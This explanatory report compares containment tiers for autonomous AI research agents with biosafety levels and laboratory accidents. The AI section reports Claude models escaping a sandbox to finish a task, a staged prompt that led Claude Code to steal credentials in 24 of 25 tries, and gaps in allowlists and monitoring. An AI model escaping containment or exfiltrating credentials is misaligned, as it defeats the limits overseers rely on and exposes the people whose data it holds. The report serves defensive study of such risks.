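# Tiering containment strength for AI agents that conduct autonomous research

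## AI research agents and what containing them means

An AI research agent is an AI model with tools that plans and carries out research steps, such as writing code, running experiments and reading results, without a person's approval at each step. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot. It becomes an agent when connected to software that runs the commands it writes on a computer and returns the output. The model uses that output to choose its next command, and this loop can repeat hundreds of times between human messages. Containment is the set of limits on what the agent can reach that its surroundings enforce, whatever the agent chooses to do.

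### From instruction to result

*When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, describes an ordinary run by Claude, the company's AI model. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, the long computations that produce a model from data. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem, access to the cluster of linked computers running the jobs, and little else. Claude worked through the running jobs, tested one setting at a time, and found a single obscure debugging flag that triggered the crash. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. The run took about two hours; Anthropic thinks the work would normally take two or three days.

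Claude had access to live jobs on the company's own machines, where a wrong command could have made matters worse. Plenty of research needs far less access. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without failing the correctness checks. The agent rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. In principle, the exercise could run entirely on one machine with no network connection.

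Companies run many agents at once because research is largely trial and error. Anthropic argues that progress depends mostly on how fast experiments run, how many can run together and how soon the results come back. In one of its projects, parallel agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. They proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. Anthropic scored the work by how much of the gap it closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, for roughly $18,000 of computing, or about $22 an hour. At that price, a company with spare computers has little reason to try its ideas one by one, although people had chosen the problem and written the scoring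 rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

Many more agents can work at once when a problem splits into pieces. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* described a project with the company PerturbAI and the institute Scripps Research. Thousands of agents searched in parallel through data from millions of brain cells for connections worth testing in the laboratory.

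### How much research agents now do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on November 18, estimates that agents given work by the company's own researchers completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, with no human intervention, in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model to its users.

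Some of the rise may come from people rather than the models. The mix of tasks changed over those months, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that researchers may have become better at choosing what to hand over. An earlier OpenAI report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), found that over roughly the first half of the year, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI said in that September report that it had an automated "research intern", by which it meant a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

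In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic instead measures how much of its research and development AI performs. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of that work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Because of that definition, and because the measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings, the figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 46%. Smaller groups also use agents for research. The ZGCM Team, a group at two research institutes in Zhongguancun that trained a compact open model, reports in *ZGCM-1* (2026) that agents managed cluster operations, data preparation and quick evaluations. Its nine core contributors rated the agents as more autonomous in experiments, monitoring and deployment than in model design.

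For containment, the volume of activity matters at least as much as the success rate, because an agent that fails at its task has had the same access for the same hours as one that succeeds. At OpenAI in October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. That is about 46 hours of activity, and nobody reads all of it as it happens. More than two thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once.

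### Sandboxes, egress, credentials and blast radius

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which an agent's code runs. In its safety documentation for the GPT-5.2-Codex model, OpenAI describes the cloud version of its sandbox as a container that is "effectively its own computer with network access disabled by default". Some developers instead use a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system and files. Code inside it can access nothing on the real machine except what someone has deliberately shared.

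Few agents can do useful research in complete isolation, because they need to fetch data, install software or call other models. Developers therefore allow some egress, which is outbound network traffic from the agent's environment, and usually restrict it to a list of approved destinations. Such lists can permit more than their writers intended. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account of three commercial products, describes a case in which a user's files could leave the sandbox through an approved destination. Anthropic had treated the list as a filter on addresses, but now suggests treating each entry as permission to use every function available at that address.

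Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let a program act on other systems. They extend an agent's reach even when the sandbox has no weakness, since an agent that holds the key to a storage account can use the account as its owner would. Anthropic addresses this by keeping credentials out of the sandbox, so they cannot leak from it through a careless user, an outside attacker or the model itself. In Claude Cowork, a product for general office work, the user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, and the agent gets a narrower session token that can be revoked separately.

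Together these settings determine the blast radius, which is the most damage an agent could do from where it runs, whatever it intends. An agent that can only read a database has a smaller blast radius than one that can write to the systems a company's customers depend on, even if both run on the same model.

### Safeguards that are not containment

Developers also train models to behave well, which is the safeguard most easily mistaken for containment. Training shapes what a model tends to do but doesn't limit what it could do if that tendency failed. In February 2026, in a staged attack on Anthropic's own staff, one of the company's researchers tricked an employee into giving Claude Code, its programming agent, a prompt that mixed routine instructions with one to copy out stored credentials. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 tries with that prompt. The test used one carefully built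 prompt and doesn't measure how often Claude misbehaves in general. But because the legitimate user gave the instruction, the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect, and Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outbound network traffic would have stopped the theft.

Monitoring means that people or software watch what an agent does and step in when something looks wrong. It works only if they notice in time. Claude Code at first asked users to approve each risky action, and they approved about 93% of the requests, paying less attention as they saw more of them. An automated replacement catches roughly 83% of overeager actions before they take effect. Containment can also hinder monitoring. Companies that tried Claude Cowork found that their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine, because the isolation that contained the agent also blocked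 the software. So far, Anthropic lets administrators collect activity logs afterwards, which it concedes falls short of live monitoring.

Filters on a model's answers address a different problem. They check the text that reaches a user, in case the user has asked for something dangerous, such as instructions for a weapon. A research agent may have no outside user, and it affects the world through the commands it runs, well before it writes up any answer.

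Containment differs from protecting a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so companies guard them against theft. That protection is aimed mostly at outsiders, while containment restricts an agent that already has legitimate access to the company's machines. The two overlap because limits on egress also make it harder for an agent to carry the weights out. But a company could have excellent protection against theft and still let its agents alter any system on its internal network.

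### Escapes and open boundaries

A breach occurs whenever an agent acts outside its intended boundary. Some breaches are escapes, in which the agent defeats a barrier that was in place. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish an assigned task, with no hostile purpose. Other breaches happen at an open boundary, where a missing or misconfigured barrier left the agent with nothing to defeat. One example is the case in which files could leave through an approved destination, even though Anthropic judged that the sandbox had worked perfectly.

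News reports tend to call both kinds of breach an escape, but the two need different responses. After an escape, a developer has to build a stronger barrier or accept that agents of that ability can beat the present one. An open boundary requires someone to check, before and during the run, that the barrier exists and covers what people think it covers, because strengthening a barrier doesn't close gaps in it. Both distinctions matter for the breaches of 2026. OpenAI reported that it paused some training after them, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic paused some training and security tests.

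### How likely, and how bad

Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood. In the company's account, the possible damage only grows as models become more capable and people give them more access. A year before it wrote this, Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. Such access is now routine because it makes developers more productive. The company says it held back Claude Mythos Preview from release in April 2026 because it judged the possible damage too great.

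The division is useful, though the two parts are less separate than they look. More capable models make fewer blunders, but Anthropic adds that they are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, including ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Greater ability can therefore raise or lower the likelihood of failure. The number of runs also matters. If one run in 100,000 ends in a breach, a researcher who starts ten runs a day should expect to wait decades to see one, while a company that starts 10,000 a day with the same model should expect one about every ten days.

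Anthropic concludes that developers should limit how much damage agents can do and then deploy them, because leaving capable agents unused forgoes more and more benefit. Anthropic sells such agents, and its account concerns products used by customers, where the company can decide in advance which folders or network addresses an agent can access. Research agents inside an AI company are harder to contain. The agent that traced the crashing jobs needed the cluster to do its work, so a sandbox without cluster access would have made the run safe but prevented the agent from completing its task.

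Even where strong containment is possible, it limits what agents can do and can disrupt research. The most tightly enclosed of Anthropic's three products, which runs code in a temporary container on the company's servers, limits potential damage the most but also restricts Claude's abilities the most. When OpenAI restored its training environment with heavier restrictions in July 2026, the computing power going into reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, dropped sharply while teams rearranged their work. No single level of containment suits every experiment, because the strictest limits would burden thousands of harmless runs and light ones would leave dangerous runs poorly contained. Biological laboratories faced a similar choice with microbes and settled on four biosafety levels, from 1 for the lightest precautions to 4 for the strictest. AI developers would need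 a comparable way to match research projects to strengths of containment, and would need to settle who makes those decisions.

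## How biological laboratories match containment to risk

### The Asilomar scale

In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences called for a pause in some experiments with recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining genetic material from different organisms. Nobody knew whether foreign genes might make a harmless bacterium dangerous. Scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide whether the pause should end. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reports that the participants agreed most of the work should go ahead, provided that the containment for each experiment matched its estimated risk as closely as possible.

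The statement described four types of containment. Minimal-risk containment meant the ordinary good practice of a clinical laboratory, such as wearing lab coats, not eating at the bench and disinfecting contaminated material promptly. For low-risk work, only laboratory staff could enter, and they had to use ventilated safety cabinets for procedures likely to release fine droplets into the air. Moderate-risk work also required gloves, filters on vacuum lines and rooms at negative pressure, so that air leaks in rather than out. A high-risk laboratory had air locks, exit showers and systems to treat its exhaust air and waste.

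Berg and colleagues then assigned kinds of experiment to these types. Combining DNA from bacteria that exchange genes in nature needed only minimal containment. If the species did not ordinarily exchange genes, the work needed at least low-risk containment because it created something new. Random fragments of DNA from warm-blooded animals called for moderate containment because they might hide viruses able to infect people. But purified DNA with a known function and no likely toxic effect needed only low-risk containment, whatever its source, so knowing more about the material could justify lighter precautions.

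The conference wanted researchers to defer some experiments because it judged that no level of containment then available was good enough for them. These were work with DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, work with toxin genes, and cultures of more than ten litres that could make harmful products.

All these assignments were based on little evidence. Berg and colleagues expected risk estimates to be "difficult and intuitive at first", and acknowledged knowing little about how well laboratory bacteria survive outside the laboratory. They proposed to start with strict standards, review them at annual meetings and tighten or relax them as evidence came in. Each investigator remained responsible for deciding whether an experiment needed more containment than the scale indicated.

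### Weakening the organism

The Asilomar statement gave more weight to biological containment than to physical containment such as cabinets and air locks. Biological containment means working with organisms that cannot survive or spread outside the laboratory. Researchers could put foreign DNA into bacteria whose growth requirements are too specific for them to live in natural environments. They could also carry the DNA on a vector, a small piece of DNA or a virus that copies itself inside a cell, that grows only in specified hosts. Berg and colleagues thought such organisms could make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude, but anyone who relied on them had to test rigorously that they were as weak as intended.

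The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, turned these ideas into rules for its grant holders in 1976. The NIH Guidelines set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. EK refers to *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain of a common gut bacterium. EK1 was the standard strain with ordinary vectors. For EK2, researchers had to show in laboratory tests that no more than about one cell in 100 million could preserve the foreign DNA outside special growing conditions. EK3 required confirming those results in animals and other realistic settings.

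Each class of permitted experiment then required a particular combination of levels on the two scales. For random fragments of primate DNA, researchers could generally choose between P3 with EK3 and P4 with EK2, so a better-tested organism could make up for a less elaborate building. NIH prohibited some experiments. It began relaxing the requirements in 1978, as the Asilomar participants had anticipated.

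Biological containment changes the organism itself, so it has no exact counterpart among the sandboxes and network limits around an AI agent. Training a model to behave well is a poor match, because a disabled bacterium has lost an ability, not just a tendency. Running an experiment on a less capable model is a closer match, when that model is good enough for the research. The duty to test would also carry over, since a developer would need evidence that the model lacked the relevant ability.

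### The four biosafety levels

American laboratories now take their levels from *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, a manual that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and NIH first issued in 1984. The current edition, the sixth, dates from 2020. In *Laboratory Biosafety Level Criteria*, a chapter of an earlier edition, CDC ranks the levels by how well they protect staff, the environment and the surrounding community. The levels are cumulative, so a level 3 laboratory also follows the requirements of levels 1 and 2.

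| Level | Typical work | Practices | Equipment | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Well-understood microbes not known to consistently cause disease in healthy adults | Hand washing, no food or drink, care with needles and blades, decontamination of waste | Open bench; lab coats, with gloves and eye protection as needed | Doors, a sink, surfaces that are easy to clean |
| 2 | Microbes that cause human disease and pose a moderate hazard | Training for the specific pathogens, restricted entry, warning signs | Safety cabinet for work that may create splashes or inhalable droplets | Self-closing doors, an eyewash, a means of decontaminating waste |
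| 3 | Pathogens that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled | Tighter control of entry, decontamination of all waste | Safety cabinet for all open handling of the pathogen; respirators as needed | Entry through two self-closing doors, inward airflow, no recirculation of exhaust air |
| 4 | Dangerous pathogens with a high risk of life-threatening infection and usually no vaccine or treatment, or related ones of unknown risk | Change of clothes on entry, shower on exit, decontamination of everything that leaves | Sealed cabinet with built-in gloves, or a full-body suit with its own air supply | Separate building or isolated zone with its own air supply, exhaust and decontamination systems |

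The lower biosafety levels depend mostly on what people do. A level 1 laboratory is an ordinary room in which staff follow good habits. From level 3 upwards, containment depends much more on the building, because inward airflow protects the corridor even when someone spills a culture. Staff behavior still matters at the highest level, since an air-supplied suit protects only a person who puts it on correctly.

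CDC and NIH describe the manual as advisory, although some bodies use it as regulation. They explain in the foreword that no single document could identify every combination of risks and precautions. The manual therefore centers on a risk assessment based on the planned procedure, which laboratories use to choose among the levels, each a standard package of precautions.

### Risk groups classify organisms, biosafety levels classify work

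Biologists also sort microbes into four risk groups, which are often confused with biosafety levels because the numbers match. A risk group describes the organism. NIH's draft biosafety policy, *Request for Comment* (2026), bases the groups on properties such as the severity of the illness, the dose needed to infect someone and how readily the microbe spreads, as well as population factors such as how many people are immune and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. Group 1 microbes don't normally make healthy adults ill, while group 4 contains pathogens such as Ebola virus.

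A biosafety level describes how a laboratory will do a particular piece of work. The trade magazine Lab Manager calls it "the conclusion of a risk assessment", which may differ for the same microbe depending on the procedure, volume and concentration. NIH describes risk groups and biosafety levels as "related but not equivalent". Laboratories often handle a risk group 3 pathogen at biosafety level 3, but a weakened strain may need less containment, and a procedure that sprays the pathogen into the air may need more.

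A capability rating for an AI model would resemble a risk group. It would not determine how much containment a project needs, because the same model might tune code on an isolated machine in one project and control a company's computing cluster in another.

### From organism to level

The manual sets out a six-step assessment, summarised in stepanlos's forum post *Biosafety Regulations (BMBL) and their relevance for AI* (2023). Laboratory staff first identify what makes the pathogen hazardous, such as how it spreads and how ill it makes people. They then look for hazards in the procedure. A centrifuge can release droplets, for example, and a needle can pierce a glove. They choose a biosafety level and any extra precautions based on both sets of hazards.

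Laboratories use the remaining steps to check that choice. In its guidance on the sixth edition, Stony Brook University tells them to review the safeguards with a biosafety professional, another expert and the institution's biosafety committee or an equivalent. They then check that staff have the skills for the work and that the safety equipment is sound. Finally, they regularly review the assessment and change it if needed. Where data are too sparse to judge the risk, the manual advises stricter safeguards than may prove necessary.

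The containment level advised for SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, depended on the procedure. During the pandemic, CDC recommended level 2 for routine diagnostic testing of patient samples and level 3 for growing the live virus. A PCR test copies short stretches of the virus's genetic material until there is enough to detect, and it works on a sample in which the laboratory has already inactivated the virus. Growing the virus produces a larger and more concentrated supply of infectious material, so a spill is more likely to infect someone, and the infection may be more severe.

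Some work fell between these levels. Laboratories that tested wastewater for the virus had to concentrate it first, and CDC allowed them to do this in a level 2 laboratory with one-way airflow if staff took level 3 precautions, including respirators. People also took rapid tests outside any laboratory. If CDC had assigned one level to all work with SARS-CoV-2, level 3 would have kept most diagnostic testing out of ordinary hospital laboratories, and level 2 would have left virus culture underprotected.

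### What the WHO put in place of fixed levels

The World Health Organization (WHO) organised earlier editions of its *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* around risk groups and biosafety levels, but stopped doing so in the fourth edition (2020). WHO explains that the numbering had led people to believe that a microbe's risk group directly determined the laboratory's biosafety level. The actual risk also depends on the procedure and on the competence of the people doing it. In the manual's example, a tube of blood containing Ebola virus poses no risk to staff until they come into contact with the blood.

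In the new approach, a laboratory first estimates the risk of an activity without any precautions. It rates the likelihood of an exposure or release as unlikely, possible or likely, and the consequences as negligible, moderate or severe. A grid combines the two ratings, so that, for instance, an unlikely event with moderate consequences is a low risk and a likely event with severe consequences is a very high one. The laboratory then decides what risk it can accept, adds precautions and estimates the risk that remains. If the remaining risk is still too high, the laboratory must add more precautions or abandon the work.

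Three sets of precautions replace the four levels:

- **Core requirements** apply to all work with biological materials. They cover good technique, training, basic facilities and waste handling, and WHO considers them enough for most clinical and diagnostic work.
- **Heightened control measures** are additions aimed at a particular hazard. If a procedure creates inhalable droplets, the laboratory needs something that captures droplets or protects staff from breathing them in.
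- **Maximum containment measures** are for the very few activities whose failure could be catastrophic, such as work with a pathogen that has been eradicated worldwide.

WHO illustrates the scheme with a pathogen that spreads through the air, can infect at a low dose and responds to treatment. PCR on an inactivated sample starts at very low risk and needs only the core requirements. Growing less than 50 millilitres to study a strain starts at high risk, which a safety cabinet reduces to low or medium. Growing more than ten litres to expose animals through the air also starts at high risk, but needs both a cabinet and respirators, which reduce the risk only to medium. The precautions depend on the activity, and even well-contained work can leave a risk that somebody has to accept.

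Cost was another reason for the change. A laboratory that equips itself for a pathogen's worst case may spend money on engineering that its tests don't require, and many countries cannot maintain such facilities. When it announced the new edition, WHO (2021) added that PCR and similar methods had replaced culturing, which is much riskier, as the main way to diagnose infections. Flexible precautions would let laboratories use limited resources where they reduce risk most.

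The manual also cites a review of recent laboratory infections, which found that most were caused by human factors rather than engineering failures. More equipment doesn't always help, because several layers of protective clothing can make hands clumsy and contaminated clothing hard to remove. WHO likewise warns against assuming that an engineered barrier is always better than protective equipment.

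WHO accepts that this flexibility will lead to different outcomes across institutions and countries. Beyond what national law requires, each organisation sets its own acceptable risk, and one short of money could be tempted to accept more. WHO forbids raising the acceptable risk to avoid paying for precautions, but it is harder for an outsider to check compliance with that rule than to check whether a laboratory has an air lock. The manual allows less freedom for maximum containment, which requires case-by-case consideration by experienced international experts, normally with government involvement.

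### Changes in the United States in 2025 and 2026

American policy is also moving away from lists of organisms, though it keeps the four biosafety levels. On July 28, 2026, the White House issued a policy on the most dangerous biological research. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes it as the first explicit US prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. Gain-of-function experiments give a pathogen new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily. Earlier federal oversight depended on a limited list of pathogens. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that the new policy is based instead on the potential consequences of the research. Some experiments are now ruled out at every containment level, as they were at Asilomar.

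NIH is separately replacing the rules that grew out of its 1976 Guidelines. It began this work in September 2025 and published a draft policy on August 19, 2026, with comments open until October 19. The existing rules cover recombinant and synthetic genetic material. The draft would also cover other laboratory biological hazards, including unmodified human pathogens, and would ease the review of low-risk work. In its *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) slides, NIH planned a final policy for autumn 2026, but none had appeared by early December.

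The draft requires a risk assessment for each experiment but keeps some fixed minimum containment levels. For example, experiments with influenza viruses that contain genes from the 1918 pandemic strain must take place at level 3 with additional precautions. For a new or emerging microbe with no established risk group or containment level, NIH would set the level before work could begin. A microbe that is missing from the lists does not automatically belong to risk group 1.

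The draft would also change who can relax containment. According to a comparison that NIH (2026) published alongside it, local biosafety committees currently need NIH's approval before they lower the containment level of any project. Under the draft, they could lower it without that approval for microbes in risk group 2. A first request involving group 3 or 4 would still go to NIH, but once NIH had approved lower containment for a particular modified pathogen, committees could approve it for later projects with that pathogen.

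Organisms assembled from many genetic sources are the hardest to classify, because they may have no obvious parent whose risk group could be the starting point. The draft tells researchers to consider the highest risk group among the sources, what each sequence does, and whether the sequences together could create a danger that none has alone. Researchers must begin by assuming that every sequence will work as it did in its original host. NIH also asked commenters whether risk groups are still a useful baseline for assessing modified microbes, or whether assessments should rely on biosafety levels instead.

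## How graded containment has failed in biological laboratories

Some of the best-documented laboratory accidents since 2000 began in laboratories with high biosafety levels. Official inquiries often found that people had classed dangerous material as harmless, trusted an unverified procedure, left nobody responsible for a shared service or failed to pass on a warning. Most of the accidents involved at least two of these failures. The inquiries seldom traced an accident to a torn glove or a broken air filter.

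| Accident | Containment | What went wrong | Time to notice | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, 2003 | Level 3 | A student handled a West Nile virus sample that also contained SARS virus | 16 days from exposure to a positive test | One infection |
| Taipei, 2003 | Level 4 | A researcher cleaned up spilled waste without full protection | About 10 days from exposure to a positive test | One infection |
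| Beijing, 2004 | Ordinary laboratory, using virus from higher containment | A treatment had failed to kill the SARS virus | About four weeks from the first illness | Nine infections, one death |
| Pirbright, England, 2007 | Category 4, the highest for animal pathogens | Live foot-and-mouth virus probably leaked from shared drains | About 8 days from the first farm infection to its confirmation | Disease at eight farm sites |
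| CDC, Atlanta, 2014 | Level 3, then level 2 | A treatment had failed to kill all the anthrax spores | 8 days from the treatment | No known infections |
| Dugway, Utah, 2004–2015 | Level 3, then laboratories with lighter containment | Radiation had failed to kill all the anthrax spores | Up to 11 years | No illness; 31 workers took antibiotics |

### Dangerous material classed as harmless

In June 2014 a CDC laboratory in Atlanta was studying whether an instrument that identifies bacteria by their proteins could detect anthrax faster than existing tests. Part of the work took place at level 2, so the staff first had to kill the bacteria at level 3. According to CDC's internal review (2014), a scientist treated eight kinds of dangerous bacteria with chemicals, spread a little of each sample on culture plates and checked the plates after 24 hours. Nothing had grown, so the scientist moved the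 rest of the material to level 2 laboratories.

The treatment came from colleagues who worked with *Brucella*, a bacterium that doesn't form spores. Anthrax spores are tough, dormant cells that can survive chemicals that kill ordinary ones. The colleagues also waited 48 hours before trusting a plate that showed no growth. The scientist checked the plates after 24 hours and meant to sterilise and discard them, but had trouble opening the steriliser's door and put them back in the incubator. A week later a second scientist found anthrax growing on one of them. CDC concluded that nobody would have discovered the mistake if the first scientist had sterilised the plates as planned.

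When CDC later tried the treatment on 50,000 spores, four survived and grew. The samples that went to level 2 had spent 24 hours in the chemicals, compared with ten minutes for the plated ones, so the agency thought it very unlikely that anyone had been exposed to live anthrax. It attributed the accident mainly to the lack of a written study plan reviewed by senior staff. It also found that the experiment had not needed a dangerous strain, because the instrument distinguishes species but not strains. Using a harmless strain would have made the later mistakes harmless too, which is the protection the Asilomar participants wanted from biological containment.

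The infection in Singapore also began with a sample containing a virus its user didn't know about. SARS, a severe and sometimes fatal respiratory disease, had stopped spreading there in May 2003. On August 23 a doctoral student visited the level 3 laboratory of the city's Environmental Health Institute to work with West Nile virus. He fell ill three days later, saw several doctors before he tested positive for SARS on September 8, and infected nobody else. The official review panel traced the infection to the laboratory in its report, *Biosafety and SARS Incident in Singapore* (Della-Porta, Chew and colleagues, 2003). The frozen sample he had used contained both viruses, and the SARS virus from his body closely matched the laboratory's strain.

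The institute specialised in insect-borne diseases but agreed during the SARS outbreak to grow live virus for groups developing diagnostic tests, according to the Singapore Government's *ENV/NEA Statement on Report of the Review Panel on New SARS Case*. Its records were so poor that the panel could not establish whether live SARS virus was in the room on the day the student visited, although it had been there two days earlier.

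A pathogen can stay mislabeled for years. From as early as 2001, CDC sent other laboratories a *Brucella* strain that it believed was a weakened vaccine strain. It discovered only in 2009, using newly available tests, that the strain was a more dangerous one. In each of these cases, people chose precautions to suit the label. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it ran a model in a light sandbox because a test had failed to reveal what the model could do.

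### Procedures that nobody had verified

A laboratory at Dugway Proving Ground, a US Army site in Utah, produced dead anthrax spores for groups developing detectors and other defences. Staff grew the spores, exposed them to gamma radiation and tested part of each batch for growth. If nothing grew, they issued a "death certificate" and shipped the batch. The summary of the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015) reports 86 batches between 2004 and 2015, all of which had passed the test.

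In May 2015 a private company in Maryland found live spores in one of Dugway's anthrax shipments. New CDC testing found live spores in 17 of the 33 batches that Dugway still had. GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, counted 575 shipments of live anthrax to 194 laboratories and contractors. *Army says failures in leadership at biodefense lab led to mishandled anthrax* (Los Angeles Times, 2016) reported that nobody fell ill, though 31 workers took antibiotics as a precaution.

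Army investigators found that nobody had scientifically validated the radiation treatment or the test that followed it. Each military laboratory used its own version of both. Researchers had little data on how the necessary dose varied with the strain or the number of spores in a batch. The investigators also could not tell whether the original tests had missed live spores or whether damaged spores had repaired themselves later. In the second case, a batch could have passed an accurate test and still become dangerous in storage.

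Testing part of a batch can also miss live spores by chance. If a batch contains *n* live spores, spread at random, and a laboratory tests a fraction *f* of it, the chance of missing all of them is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, even if every live spore in the tested portion grows. A laboratory that tests 5% of a batch with ten live spores will miss them all about 60% of the time. Only testing the whole batch would guarantee that none remained, and that would leave nothing to ship. Yet US rules required a laboratory with even one live spore to register with CDC, and exempted a laboratory whose spores were all dead. The Army investigators called this standard statistically unattainable.

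Two official inquiries disagreed about whether staff had followed their protocols. A Defense Department committee reported in July 2015 that they appeared to have done so, but that the protocols were deficient, according to the trade publication Inside Defense. The Army's investigation, finished that December, found that staff did not always follow the rules and that some had manipulated or carelessly completed death certificates. The Army also described a culture of complacency going back to at least 2008. But it could not say that better conduct would have prevented the shipments, because careful staff would still have depended on a treatment and a test of unknown reliability.

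In spring 2004 two researchers at China's National Institute of Virology in Beijing separately caught SARS. Chinese investigators concluded that the institute had treated the virus to inactivate it, then used it in an ordinary laboratory without properly checking that the treatment had worked. One of the researchers infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who passed the virus to others. That researcher had been ill for about four weeks before the authorities recognised the outbreak.

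### A shared drain without an owner

Foot-and-mouth disease spreads quickly among cattle, sheep and pigs. An epidemic in 2001 cost Britain about £8 billion. In 2007 only two organisations in the country had permission to work with the live virus, and they shared a site at Pirbright in Surrey. The Institute for Animal Health, a publicly funded research body, used small quantities in experiments. Merial, a private company, grew the virus in 6,000-litre batches to make vaccine.

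Each organisation treated its liquid waste with disinfectant and released it into pipes that joined on the institute's land. The pipes led to a plant, run by the institute, that held the waste in caustic soda for 24 hours before releasing it to the sewer. Regulators counted the pipes as part of the site's containment because the first treatment might leave some virus alive.

Merial's disinfectant had to work on semi-solid debris, which can shield a virus, but nobody had validated it for that use. Merial's site director estimated that perhaps 10% of the virus from a batch remained in the debris. In *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus*, Spratt (2007) calculated that even if the disinfectant destroyed 99.99% of that virus, the two batches made that July would have sent about a billion infectious units into the pipes.

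The site engineers believed that some of the pipes were 50 years old. Inspectors found misaligned joints, tree roots, corrosion and poorly sealed manholes. None of the defects would have caused major concern in an ordinary drain, but these pipes had to hold live virus. The institute, Merial, the environment department (Defra) and the institute's funding council had exchanged letters about replacing them since 2003. Work stalled over the cost, the specification, how far Merial's responsibility extended and whether a planned redevelopment of the site would change the requirements.

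Heavy rain fell around July 20, 2007, while contractors were driving lorries and diggers over the ground above the pipes. Lorries then carried uncovered soil along a lane beside a farm. Investigators estimate that cattle there caught the virus around July 26. Tests confirmed the disease on August 3, and within a day scientists had matched the strain to Pirbright. The government declared the outbreak over on September 8, but tests confirmed another case four days later. The disease reached eight farm sites.

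Spratt thought the virus had most likely escaped through leaking drains and on contaminated vehicles, but he had no samples showing live virus in the pipes or soil and could not establish which organisation had released it. He thought the pipes had probably leaked for months or years without causing an outbreak. If so, the lack of earlier outbreaks was no evidence that the drains were sound, and an unusual combination of rain and traffic exposed the existing fault.

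A year later the House of Commons Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Committee concluded that every shared site needs a clearly identified "controlling mind" to manage the risks the site creates. AI research groups can face a similar problem when several run agents on one computing cluster and each assumes another team maintains the cluster's network limits.

### Warnings that went no further

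Merial's site director at Pirbright knew about the danger and told Spratt that live virus very likely entered the drains. The institute's safety officer had never heard this, although the institute ran the pipes and the treatment plant. Defra had written to Merial in 2004 that the company's waste could still be infectious. In *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007*, a review for the prime minister, Anderson (2008) found that officials had never formally raised the overall danger with their superiors and had accepted it as a "tacit risk".

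The institute and Merial still did not fully share information after the outbreak, although Defra made an agreement to do so a condition of Merial's new licence. In November 2007 a faulty valve at Merial released live virus into the drains again, and the institute told Anderson it had not known that Merial had restarted production. The virus did not escape from the drains, because the government had also insisted on repairs to them.

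The CDC laboratory responsible for the 2014 accident had a warning in 2006, when it sent out vials of anthrax DNA that turned out to contain live bacteria. It then introduced new checks, but wrote them for DNA samples. The 2014 experiment used protein samples, and the scientist assumed they didn't need the filtering step that removed spores from DNA samples. Also in 2014, a CDC influenza laboratory accidentally contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with the deadly H5N1 strain and shipped it to another government laboratory. The agency's leaders learned of this months later, while finishing their report on the anthrax accident.

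Army investigators found that Dugway's managers had repeatedly failed to investigate earlier accidents, had blamed outside organisations and had played down the seriousness of some incidents in reports to headquarters.

### What a stricter level would have changed

Working at level 3 would have equipped the CDC laboratories that received the anthrax samples, the laboratories that received Dugway's spores, and the Beijing laboratory to handle live material. But their staff chose lighter containment because they believed the material was dead, so a rule requiring level 3 only for live material would not have changed their decision. The rule would also have had to cover material believed to be dead.

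Such a rule would greatly restrict research, because killing a pathogen allows many more laboratories to work on it. The Army investigators instead suggested exempting quantities too small to infect anyone from the strictest controls. CDC required its laboratories to validate every inactivation method, send written proof with each transfer and have the receiving laboratory check the material again. Those measures address the mistake directly, which a stricter containment level for the original laboratory would not have done.

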